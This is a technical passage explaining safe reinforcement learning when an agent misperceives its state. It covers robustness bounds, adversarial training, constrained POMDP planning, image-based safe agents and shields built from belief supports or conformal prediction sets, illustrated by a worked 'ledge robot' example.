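How much extra harm can misreading cause? Liu and colleagues answer with a bound that depends on how far the reading can be from the truth and how sharply the policy reacts to the difference. They assume that the perceived state is always within a distance ε of the true one. They also assume a smooth policy: moving the state by a distance x changes the policy's action probabilities by at most Lx, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Let c_max be the highest cost of a single step, and ω the highest probability, over all actions, of entering a costly state at the next step. If the agent misreads only the current state, its expected cost from there rises by at most

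2Lε ( ω c_max + γ c_max / (1 − γ) )

If it may misread every state, and its policy meets the budget d with perfect perception, then

J_C ≤ d + 2Lε c_max ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) ( ω + γ/(1 − γ) )

where ω is now the highest value in any state.

The ledge robot's camera gives a verdict and no distance, so the bound needs a variant of the example. Suppose the robot measures how far it is from the nearest ledge. Its chance of driving fast rises evenly from 0.5 at the edge to 1 at five metres, and its sensor is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres. Then L = 0.1 per metre and Lε = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ω = 0.1, the permitted excess is

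0.02 × (100 + 396) × 99.1 ≈ 983

The budget is 1, and even an agent that causes harm at every step has a discounted total of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The actual excess is at most 0.1, because a misreading raises the robot's chance of driving fast by at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.001 harms per step. The sensor would have to be accurate to about 0.05 millimetres for the bound to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1.

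The bound is so loose because it allows for one wrong action leading to harm at every later step, which produces the factor of 99.1. This cannot happen to the robot, because its actions do not affect later steps, but it could happen to a helicopter. The proof also builds on the bound for Constrained Policy Optimization, which is itself weak for long horizons.

The excess is zero if the sensor is perfect or if the agent acts the same way in every state (L = 0). A policy that switches abruptly from slow to fast at two metres has no finite L, so the bound does not limit its excess near that point.

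Training a policy to act similarly on neighbouring states can reduce the harm from perception errors, but the policy may still act dangerously on all of those states. Liu and colleagues tested an existing method that penalises a policy for acting differently on the true state and on a misread one. In one task with a simulated car, it reduced the cost under harmful errors from 184 to 14 per episode. In another task with the car, the cost rose from 39 to 126.

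### Random and worst-case errors

The camera's error rates describe random errors, which occur with fixed probabilities. The smoothness bound concerns worst-case errors, where an imagined opponent picks the most damaging misreading within the distance ε at every step. A worst-case analysis needs no error rates and covers any pattern of errors within that distance, but it can lead to very cautious behavior. If an opponent could choose every camera report, the camera would be useless, and the ledge robot could drive fast on at most half of all steps without exceeding its budget. Its reward would be 1.5 instead of 1.9.

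A missed ledge also can't be described as a small error of size ε, because it changes the perception output from one category to another.

The worst case depends on how a policy is scored. Much research on observation errors considers reward alone. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, evaluates a policy by its reward under an optimal attacker. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes a guaranteed minimum reward under bounded errors. It finds that risk-averse training raises this minimum at first but eventually lowers it, because the policy becomes too conservative. A corresponding safety guarantee would have to set a maximum on cost.

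*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) observes that the true state and the misread state usually have the same best action. This holds for the ledge robot when only reward counts, because driving fast always earns more. The safety limit is the only reason the robot needs to tell ledges from clear ground.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues confirm that perception errors can lower reward without making the agent less safe. In a running task with a simulated four-legged robot, errors chosen to lower reward cut it by 180 to 498, while the cost stayed near zero. Errors chosen to raise reward increased the cost in the same task from 1.3 to 121. A test based only on reward would wrongly rank the first kind of error as more dangerous than the second.

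### Training with errors

Since an agent trained on perfect observations has no reason to keep a safety margin, Liu and colleagues train it on faulty ones. In each round of this adversarial training, the agent acts on misread states, with the most harmful errors possible within the distance ε. The simulator records the true reward and cost, and a primal-dual method updates the policy and the multiplier. The permitted error starts small and grows over the rounds, because large early errors can keep the agent from exploring at all.

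They tested this with a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot (the "ant"). In the Run tasks, the robot had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond the safe region. The simulator calculated cost from the robot's true position and speed, and the cost limit was 5 per episode. Each cell gives the average for ordinary training, then the average for adversarial training with errors chosen to raise cost.

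| Task | Reward, no errors | Cost, no errors | Cost, random errors | Cost, errors chosen to raise cost | Cost, errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 506 | 0.2, 0.0 | 16.7, 0.0 | 184.0, 0.0 | 184.1, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 263 | 0.0, 0.0 | 20.5, 0.0 | 79.0, 3.0 | 78.8, 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 615 | 1.3, 0.0 | 2.2, 0.0 | 65.6, 2.2 | 120.7, 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 270 | 1.3, 0.0 | 29.6, 0.0 | 38.6, 1.4 | 89.2, 9.0 |
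| Drone-Circle | 707, 310 | 4.6, 0.0 | 14.3, 0.0 | 24.1, 0.9 | 20.0, 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 122 | 4.5, 1.2 | 4.9, 1.4 | 67.4, 1.9 | 80.6, 9.0 |

After ordinary training, every robot stayed within the limit when it saw the true state. Random errors, with no adversary choosing them, were enough to break the limit in four of the six tasks. Adversarial training greatly reduced the cost in every task with errors, but it also reduced the reward by 10% to 56%.

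In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the most costly errors of size ε stays within it under all errors of that size. The last two columns, however, show that in five tasks, errors chosen to raise reward caused more cost than errors chosen to raise cost, and pushed the adversarially trained robots over the limit. The training errors were therefore not the most costly ones. An approximate search finds them using learned estimates of cost, so the guarantee does not carry over to the experiment. Robots trained against reward-raising errors did somewhat better, keeping the average cost at 6.8 or less under both kinds of error.

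Training an agent with random perception errors is a poor substitute for training it with errors chosen to raise cost. On the Car-Run task, an agent trained with random errors had a cost of 1.0 when tested with random errors, but 183.8 when tested with errors chosen to raise cost.

Adversarial training also relies on an independent cost record. A robot that computed its cost from the misread states would have no incentive to become more careful. Liu and colleagues also mention that the method may become unstable in complex problems, and that a real robot would have to act on deliberately false readings while it collects data, which is expensive. Acting on false readings would also be dangerous.

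### Errors that persist over time

Real perception errors often last for many steps, as when a lens is dirty. Suppose the ledge robot's lens is dirty in one run out of five, and the camera misses every ledge in those runs and none in the others. The shielded robot still averages 0.004 harms per step. The share of its 100-step runs that include any harm falls from 33% to 17%, but a run with a dirty lens has two harms on average.

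Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study worst-case errors that build up over time. They limit how much the error can change from one step to the next, and let this limit grow with the size of the earlier errors. Their method trains a network to estimate the worst-case cost W, defined by

W(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ maximum over a′ of W(s′, a′) ]

where a′ ranges over all actions that the policy might take if it misread the next state s′ by up to ε. The agent then has to keep W within its budget, in place of the ordinary expected cost. This avoids training a separate opponent. (The training formula in the paper has a minimum where this definition has a maximum, which is presumably a misprint.) Two additional constraints make the sequence of rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

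They compared TCRL with the adversarial training of Liu and colleagues in four simulated tasks with a ball and a car. The table shows the average cost per episode.

| Task | Ordinary training, persistent errors | Adversarial training, persistent errors | TCRL, persistent errors | Adversarial training, step-by-step errors | TCRL, step-by-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
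| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under persistent errors, by a wide margin in the two ball tasks and by very little in the two car tasks. Under step-by-step errors chosen to raise cost, the older method does better in all four. Each method is safest against the kind of error it was designed for, so a designer has to know which kind to expect. Neither set of experiments shows which kind a robot with a camera would face, because both add errors to a simulator's description of the state and use no perception network.

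## How can a cost limit be met when the state must be inferred?

Adversarial training makes a policy cautious enough to withstand misread states, but the policy still treats each report as the true state. An agent that knows its perception error rates can instead use them to infer the true state from its reports. This problem can be modeled as a constrained POMDP, which adds a cost c and a budget d to a POMDP. It has the same objective and limit as a constrained MDP, but the policy may use only the history of reports and actions, and the expected total reward and cost also average over perception errors. The cost depends on the true state, so harm counts whether or not the camera detected the ledge.

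### A constrained MDP over beliefs

The agent can plan on its belief b as if the belief were the state. The reward and cost of an action are then averages over the states the agent might be in:

R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

c(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) c(s, a)

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the next report, so the beliefs form an MDP. Adding the cost makes it a constrained MDP. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction with full histories instead of beliefs. Every policy has the same expected reward and cost in the new model as in the original, and an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the cost limit.

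The ledge robot has only two beliefs to plan for, one after each report. After a "clear" report the chance of a ledge is 0.05, so driving fast causes 0.005 expected harms. After a "ledge" report the chance is 0.8, so driving fast causes 0.08. "Clear" reports occur on 0.8 of steps, so driving fast after all of them uses 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 of the 0.010 limit. The remaining 0.006 allows fast driving on another 0.006 / 0.08 = 0.075 of all steps, which is 37.5% of the steps with a "ledge" report. The reward is 1 + 0.8 + 0.075 = 1.875.

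| Policy | Fast after "clear" | Fast after "ledge" | Reward per step | True harm per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats reports as the state | 100% | 50% | 1.900 | 0.0120 |
| Best policy over beliefs | 100% | 37.5% | 1.875 | 0.0100 |
| Slow after every "ledge" report | 100% | 0% | 1.800 | 0.0040 |
| Ignores the camera | 50% | 50% | 1.500 | 0.0100 |

The camera's errors reduce the robot's reward by only 0.025, from the 1.9 it could earn with perfect perception to 1.875. The robot again needs to randomize to earn this much, because the best deterministic policy within the budget earns 1.8.

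The Lagrange multiplier rises from 10 to 12.5 because one in five "ledge" reports is a false alarm. To avoid one harm, the robot has to slow down after 12.5 reports on average, rather than at 10 real ledges. A primal-dual learner with a good bump sensor would find this multiplier without knowing the camera's error rates.

### A tighter budget on the same reports

An engineer may prefer to keep software that computes harm from the camera's reports and to correct only the budget. That software counts 0.1 harms for each fast step after a "ledge" report and none after a "clear" one. If the robot drives fast after a share x of its "ledge" reports, then

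computed harm = 0.2 × 0.1 × x = 0.020x

true harm = 0.004 + 0.016x

At x = 0.375, the true harm is 0.010 and the computed harm is 0.0075. Lowering the budget from 0.010 to 0.0075 therefore gives exactly the best policy over beliefs.

The engineer can't find this figure by subtracting the uncorrected robot's excess of 0.002, because the policy changes with the budget, and the gap between true and computed harm changes with the policy. The subtraction gives a budget of 0.008, which results in x = 0.4 and a true harm of 0.0104.

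Tightening the budget works only if the camera is accurate enough. If the camera missed half of all ledges, driving fast after every "clear" report would cause 0.010 harms per step, which is the whole limit, so the tightened budget would have to be zero. With a worse camera, even a budget of zero would be too loose, because the harm would occur on steps where the software computes none. The robot would then have to slow down after some "clear" reports, and a budget on computed harm would not make it do so.

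### Why exact solutions are usually out of reach

The robot has only two beliefs because its steps are independent. Suppose instead that it stands still and takes two pictures of the same ground, with independent errors. After two "clear" reports, the chance of a ledge is 1.1%. After a "ledge" report followed by a "clear" one, it is 46%. The latest report is the same in both cases, but driving fast is about forty times as dangerous in the second. If the ground never changes, the oldest picture is as informative as the newest, so the best policy may depend on the whole history.

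The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A plan for n steps is a first action and, for each possible report, a plan for the remaining n − 1 steps. With two actions and two reports, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. Solvers discard the many plans that are never worth using, but Zaccaria and colleagues note that planning remains intractable in general, even with a known model. If the agent must also learn the model, it may need exponentially many samples in the worst case.

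### Planning with a known model

Practical planners settle for approximate solutions, and some do so by solving the linear programme for constrained MDPs over a finite set of beliefs. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) describes a 2015 method that solves the programme for a set of reachable beliefs, then adds more where a good policy needs them. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) uses a grid of beliefs and compares its results with those of the 2015 method.

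A belief that falls between the chosen points is usually represented by a weighted average of its neighbours, which can understate the expected harm. Suppose the ledge robot's programme contains only the beliefs 0.05 and 0.8, and the robot reaches a belief of 0.425. The programme treats this as an even chance of being at either point and assumes the robot will learn which. It can then plan to drive fast only at 0.05, with an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. The real robot doesn't get that information. If it drives fast half the time at 0.425, its expected harm is 0.021, more than eight times as much. A designer should therefore simulate the finished policy and check its cost.

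Methods that compute a whole policy in advance work only for small sets of states, actions and reports, according to *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023). Forward search avoids this by planning only from the current belief. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a version that Jongmin Lee and colleagues published in 2018. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, and each round of the search works roughly as follows:

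1. Draw a possible true state from the belief and simulate a future from it, favouring actions with a high estimated reward minus λ times their estimated cost.
2. Use the simulated rewards and costs to update the estimates along that branch.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost at the root of the tree exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.

The multiplier thus converges during planning, and any harm before it converges happens only in simulation. The planner needs a simulator that models both the world and the camera accurately. The known guarantee for this method is also asymptotic, so it does not bound how far over the cost limit the agent may be when it has to stop searching and act.

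A search tree that branches on every possible report becomes useless when reports are continuous, because no report occurs twice. The 2022 planner for continuous spaces therefore limits the number of branches and adds new ones gradually. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites two later planners. One adjusts multipliers recursively to make the search less short-sighted. The other, ConstrainedZero, limits the probability of failure instead of the expected cost.

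*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reuses ordinary POMDP solvers. It solves a series of unconstrained problems with reward R − λc, updating λ after each one by a rule that does nearly as well on average as the best fixed λ. In the ledge example, the robot drives fast everywhere when λ is below 12.5 and slows down after every "ledge" report when λ is above 12.5. Choosing randomly between these two policies, with probability 37.5% for the first and 62.5% for the second, meets the budget exactly.

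### Using the last few reports as the state

Zaccaria and colleagues replace the full history with a window of the last l actions and the l + 1 reports around them. There are finitely many windows, so they can serve as the states of an ordinary constrained MDP. Each window's reward and cost are computed from the belief the agent would have if the run had started at the beginning of the window.

This works only if old reports lose their influence. The assumption, called uniform filter stability, concerns two agents with different histories that now take the same action and receive the same report. If b₁ and b₂ are their beliefs before, and b₁′ and b₂′ their beliefs after, then

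‖b₁′ − b₂′‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b₁ − b₂‖

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1, where ‖·‖ is the total variation distance. After l steps, whatever happened before the window can change the belief by at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

Whether this holds depends on how quickly the world changes and how informative the reports are. Suppose that at each step the ground near the ledge robot stays the same with probability 0.25, and is otherwise redrawn with the usual 20% chance of a ledge. The prediction step of Bayes' rule then shrinks any gap between two beliefs to a quarter of its size. A "ledge" report can then widen a small gap by a factor of up to 1.5, which leaves at most 0.38 of the original gap, so κ = 0.62.

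If the ground stays the same with probability 0.5, the stretching can outweigh the shrinking, so a single "ledge" report can widen a gap by 10% and the assumption fails. The gap still shrinks by more than half over any two steps, and Zaccaria and colleagues say their results extend to a weaker condition of this kind.

The error in the belief causes an error in the total cost. Let Δ be the largest possible difference between a policy's cost in the true problem and in the window model, with each step's cost between 0 and 1. The cost of the current step can be wrong by 2(1 − κ)ˡ. The probabilities of the next reports can be wrong by the same amount in total, and each report leads to future costs of up to 1/(1 − γ). Any difference that remains after the next step counts γ times. So

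Δ ≤ 2(1 − κ)ˡ + γ × 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the error term

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and l = 10, this is about 0.195.

The remedy is again to tighten the budget, because a policy that costs at most d − δ(l) in the window model costs at most d in reality. This works only if the original problem has a policy whose cost is more than 2δ(l) below d, which is a stronger form of the Slater condition.

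For the ledge robot with κ = 0.62 and γ = 0.99, a window of 11 gives an error term of 0.48, so the robot would have to plan with only 0.52 of its discounted budget of 1. This is far more cautious than necessary, because on that terrain a report from two steps earlier shifts the robot's belief by only about two percentage points. A much shorter window would work nearly as well.

### A learner with a guarantee

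Zaccaria and colleagues find a policy for the window model with a primal-dual learner that compares its cost with the tightened budget and keeps λ below a fixed ceiling. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round, it estimates the value Q of each action in each window under the reward R − λc. It then multiplies the action's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

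They prove that, averaged over K rounds, the reward lost and the cost above the true budget are each bounded by the sum of a window error, an estimation error and a term that shrinks like 1/√K. They believe this is the first result to bound both quantities after a finite number of rounds for an agent that must learn a constrained POMDP.

The bound on excess cost has large constants. For the gridworld in their experiments, its last term is about 362/√K after K rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the bound allows an average excess of 3.6, five times the budget, even if the other two errors are zero. The last term falls to a tenth of the budget after about 27 million rounds.

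The bound on lost reward is even weaker for short windows. With κ = 0.5 and a policy that stays 0.475 below the budget, the window error alone allows a loss of about 46 at l = 10, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. At l = 20 the allowed loss is below 0.01, but the gridworld's five reports and four actions then produce about 5 × 10²⁶ possible windows.

The guarantee also covers only the average of the policies, so any single policy, including the last, can exceed the budget. Zaccaria and colleagues name safe exploration as future work. If the learner estimates its values from samples, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the required accuracy, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. This rate holds if the policies keep trying every action in every window often enough.

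In the 7 × 7 gridworld, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, where it stays once it arrives, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. In 30% of steps, a random move replaces the one it chose. The agent sees one of the labels "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" and "goal" instead of its position, and in 10% of steps the label is random. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 0.692.

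Zaccaria and colleagues computed reference policies with full knowledge of the model. For the policies without access to the state, they used SARSOP, an approximate POMDP planner. The learner's figures are averages over all the policies from 10,000 rounds, tested in the true gridworld.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: sees its position, budget applies | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Reference: position hidden, no budget | 3.898 | 1.302 |
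| Reference: position hidden, budget applies | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Learner, l = 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Learner, l = 1 | 1.885 | 1.233 |
| Learner, l = 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learner, l = 3 | 3.175 | 0.991 |
| Learner, l = 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 |

Hiding the agent's position lowers reward by 0.74 under the same budget, while imposing the budget on an agent whose position is hidden lowers it by only 0.47. Longer windows raise reward and reduce cost, as the theory predicts. But the learner with the longest window is still 34% over budget, so its reward is not comparable with the reference of 3.426.

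These runs used the full budget of 0.692 without tightening because κ was unknown for the gridworld. If κ were 0.5, the tightened budget would be negative for every window shorter than nine. In a separate test with l = 3, Zaccaria and colleagues lowered the budget in steps to 0.336, and both cost and reward fell. A designer who does not know κ can tune the budget this way, but needs a reliable record of the true cost to know when to stop.

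### Learning a compressed belief from camera images

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so an agent that sees images can't list its possible windows or look up error rates in a table. Instead, it can train a neural network to compress the history into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and to update this list after every action and image. Because the network learns to predict the next image, the reward and the cost, the latent state tends to keep information that helps with those predictions. The agent uses the latent state in place of the belief, but it isn't guaranteed to contain correct probabilities.

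*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduces Safe SLAC, an agent that adds a cost limit to the method from *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019). A network called the safety critic estimates the future cost of each action from the latent state, and the policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times that estimate.

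Hogewind and colleagues adjust λ by comparing the cost that the simulator records in each training episode with the agent's budget. They still use the safety critic to steer the policy away from dangerous actions, but its estimates were so biased that an agent that also used them to adjust λ did not learn a safe policy.

They tested Safe SLAC on six simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. It ended within the budget on every task except one with a four-legged robot, where it earned much more reward than other methods but slightly exceeded the limit. When λ changed three times as fast, both cost and reward fell.

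In another task, the robot had to push a box that blocked its camera. It stayed safe but earned almost no reward, whereas agents with other sensors did much better. A policy that used the latent state earned more reward than one that used a short window of recent images and actions, and both were safe. Training was not safe, because it started with 60,000 steps of random actions.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also uses the learned model to plan. Before each action, one version of the agent simulates many action sequences in the model, keeps those whose predicted cost is below the limit, and favours the ones with the highest reward. If too few sequences pass, it favours those with the lowest cost. Another version saves time by training a policy on simulated sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier.

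On five tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer's trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier image-based method, with 94.3% less cost. The planner did better than the trained policy among moving obstacles but worse at pushing a box precisely. Every episode starts away from the hazards, so an agent that stands still incurs no cost. The difficulty is earning reward at nearly zero cost, and SafeDreamer's ability to do this depended heavily on how well its model reconstructed the images.

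### Using the true state during training only

An agent that will later have only a camera can still use the true state during training if it trains in a simulator. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on images and another on the simulator's state. The networks that estimate future reward and cost use information from both. The policy receives only the latent state from the images, which training pushes towards a version that also contains the true state. After training, the agent uses only the image model and the policy.

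In three navigation tasks, the agent's average cost was between 0.43 and 0.83 per episode of 1,000 steps. Training took 28% longer than SafeDreamer's. Most of the gain came from improving the latent state, and giving the true state to the estimating networks alone helped only a little. In some tasks the extra information did not help.

A simpler idea, which did badly in their tests, is to train a policy that sees the true state and have the camera policy imitate it. The ledge robot shows why this can be unsafe. A teacher with perfect perception drives fast on clear ground and at half of all ledges. It drives fast on 60% of the steps that the camera reports as "ledge", because some are false alarms, and on 97.5% of those reported as "clear". The teacher slows down only at real ledges, but a student that copies these frequencies cannot reliably tell which steps those are. It earns 1.9, like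 its teacher, but causes 0.0135 harms per step, 35% over budget.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that the best value for an agent that sees the true state, averaged over the belief, is never lower than the best value for an agent that has only the belief. The theorem does not support their conclusion that agents without the extra information underestimate risk. The higher value is for an agent that will always see the state, so it is an upper limit for a robot with a camera. A ledge robot with a correct belief expects 0.010 harms per step and causes 0.010, so it does not underestimate its risk.

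### Where the cost signal comes from

All three image-based methods rely on a cost signal from the simulator while they learn.

| Method | Input to the finished policy | Cost signal in training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Latent state from images | Simulator |
| SafeDreamer | Latent state from images | Simulator |
| PIGDreamer | Latent state from images | Simulator, with a cost predictor that sees the true state |
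| SafeDojo | Images and instructions | Prediction by a learned video model |

Their good results therefore show that an agent can learn to infer danger from images if something else detects the harm correctly. A robot that learns outside a simulator would need a bump sensor or a person to do this. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) reduces the need for real trials by generating some training data from a latent model that includes a learned predictor of safety.

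*SafeDojo* (2026) relies more heavily on prediction. It trains robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input, and estimates an action's collision risk from a video model's internal representation of the future. The policy can then practise dangerous actions without real collisions. But it learns from a perceived cost, like the harm scores in Safe RLHF, so it may come to favour actions whose danger the video model misses.

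Some dangers are not visible in images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that must avoid overheating but learns only from colour images. Its latent state may contain no information about temperature, in which case the robot cannot enforce a limit on heat. The paper proposes checking for such gaps before use by measuring how much information the latent state contains about the safety label and how accurately a classifier can predict the label from it. The check needs recorded labels, so someone has to measure the temperature in another way at least once.

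## How can a shield act when it knows only a set of possible states?

A shield for a known state is a table that lists the allowed actions for each state. An agent that misreads its state looks up the wrong row. If it can narrow its situation down to a set B of possible states, it can instead look up every row in the set and keep only the actions that appear in all of them:

allowed(B) = every action that is in allowed(s) for all s in B

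If the true state is in B, any action that passes this test is allowed in the true state, so the agent does not need to know which state that is. But a larger B leaves fewer actions that pass, and sometimes none.

Researchers obtain the set either by keeping every state that the history has not ruled out or by using conformal prediction, a calibration method that produces a set containing the true state with a chosen probability.

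### Every state that is still possible

The belief support is the set of states with nonzero probability in the agent's belief. An agent can track it without knowing any probabilities. After the agent takes action a and receives report o, the new support contains every state that it could have reached from the old support by taking a and that could have produced o.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) gives the example of a small maze in which three short passages lead south from a corridor. The middle passage ends at a goal, and the other two end at cells the agent must avoid. Halfway down, all three look the same. If the agent starts there without knowing which passage it is in, its support (the set of cells it might be in) contains three cells. Going south from two of them leads to a cell it must avoid, so a shield allows only north. At the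 top, the three junctions look different, so the agent learns where it is. If it then walks to the middle passage and goes down one cell, its support is a single cell and the shield lets it continue south. The agent sees the same thing as at the start, but the shield now allows more actions because the support includes what the agent learned on the way.

The ledge robot's support never shrinks in this way. Its camera can report "clear" at a ledge and "ledge" on clear ground, so both states remain possible after either report. The shield therefore always blocks fast driving, and the robot drives slowly, earning 1.0 with no harm. A camera that missed one ledge in a million would give the same result. If the camera missed no ledges but still raised its usual false alarms, a "clear" report would rule out a ledge. The robot could then drive fast on 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of steps and earn 1.76.

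### Planning over sets

A shield that checks actions only against the current set of possible states can let the agent reach a set in which no action is safe for every state. Suppose a robot may be in either of two rooms that look identical. In one room the left exit is safe and the right exit is fatal, and in the other it is the reverse, so no action is safe in both. The shield must therefore also block earlier actions that could leave the robot unsure which room it is in.

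Junges and colleagues treat each set of possible states as a single state of a new MDP and look for that MDP's winning region. In principle, the marking procedure used for known states can find this region if it starts from every set that contains a state to avoid. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow it is in the winning region. However, 50 states can form more than 10¹⁵ sets, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every exact method needs exponential time on some inputs.

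Their faster method builds up the region from the goal:

1. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, searches for a simple policy that reaches the goal safely from some set not yet in the region. The policy reacts only to the current report.
2. The program adds that set to the region.
3. Later policies may switch to an earlier one once they reach a set that it covers.
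4. The search repeats until the solver finds nothing new.

The program stores only the largest sets, because a policy that is safe from every state in a set is also safe from every state in any subset of it. The search may end before it has found the whole winning region, but the shield is then stricter than necessary and still safe. Junges and colleagues report that the method can handle models with billions of belief supports. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the method to protect a planner that searches forward from the current belief. That planner stores only the region and checks each action when the search reaches it.

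An agent that obeys the shield never enters a state it must avoid. If the specification also includes a goal, the agent reaches it with probability one, provided it keeps trying every allowed action. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), what the designer has to know about the possible transitions depends on the rule. If the rule only specifies what to avoid, the model may contain extra transitions but must not omit real ones, as when the state is known. If the rule also includes a goal, the list of possible transitions has to be exact, because a transition that doesn't exist could make the goal look reachable.

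The shield also requires a list of possible perception errors, and data cannot show that the list is complete. One kind of error never occurred in the TaxiNet counts, so a shield built from them would treat it as impossible. But finding no such error in 2,101 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.14%. If the designer instead lists every conceivable error, the shield may allow almost nothing, like the ledge robot's.

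### Experiments with support-based shields

Carr and colleagues tested their shield on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point or escaping a faster robot with a limited field of view. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. Some agents lost their shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or as the probability that it applied gradually fell. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks with the learning algorithm REINFORCE.

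| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes included a violation. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent broke the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. It had not learned to avoid the dangers that the shield had prevented, because it had never experienced them. Switching the shield off gradually worked far better, but part of the improvement during learning came from the shield, which was still blocking some actions. The count of only five violations after learning is better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid them, but it also shows that the shield was still needed if no violation is acceptable.

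Shields also made learning faster. In the maze of traps, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In a task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, which gave a reward of −100 when 991 was possible. But a shield does not guide the agent to its goal. In the escape task, random actions reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one.

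Some agents received the belief support as an extra input. This helped them learn, though less than the shield did, and it did not make unshielded agents safe. The support lists the states the agent may be in, but the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous in them.

In these tasks, the shield had a correct list of everything that could happen, so the experiments are weak evidence of how it would perform with a neural network whose errors are only partly known. Scarbro and Mangal tested the same kind of shield with noisier perception. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, each perception report almost identified the state, and 97% to 99% of runs were safe. In a grid with 50 states and only three different reports, 98% to 99% of runs ended in a stuck state. A third task had too many reachable sets for the program to compute the region.

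The fourth task was a version of TaxiNet in which an agent that knows its state can stay safe with certainty. The winning region was empty because every set of possible states the agent could reach contained states that required conflicting actions. Shields that use probabilities could still act in this task.

### Sets from conformal prediction

Scarbro and colleagues keep the sets smaller by leaving out states that the perception network considers unlikely. Such a network typically gives every state a number between 0 and 1 and reports the state with the highest. These numbers look like probabilities but are often inaccurate. Conformal prediction turns them into sets with a controlled error rate. The standard procedure has four steps:

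1. Collect n calibration images with known true states, none of which the network saw in training.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the network's number for the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new image, compute a score for every possible state, and output the set of states whose score does not exceed the threshold.

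If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the score of its true state is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which gives the coverage statement

Pr(the true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, because a bad one simply produces larger sets.

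Scarbro and colleagues then take an ordinary shield with an absolute risk threshold p and allow only the actions that it permits in every state of the set. Whenever the set contains the true state, an allowed action has a risk of at most p. The designer does not have to model the camera or have the agent track a belief. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to image segmentation, so that a navigating agent can allow for hazards its network may have missed.

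### The taxiing study

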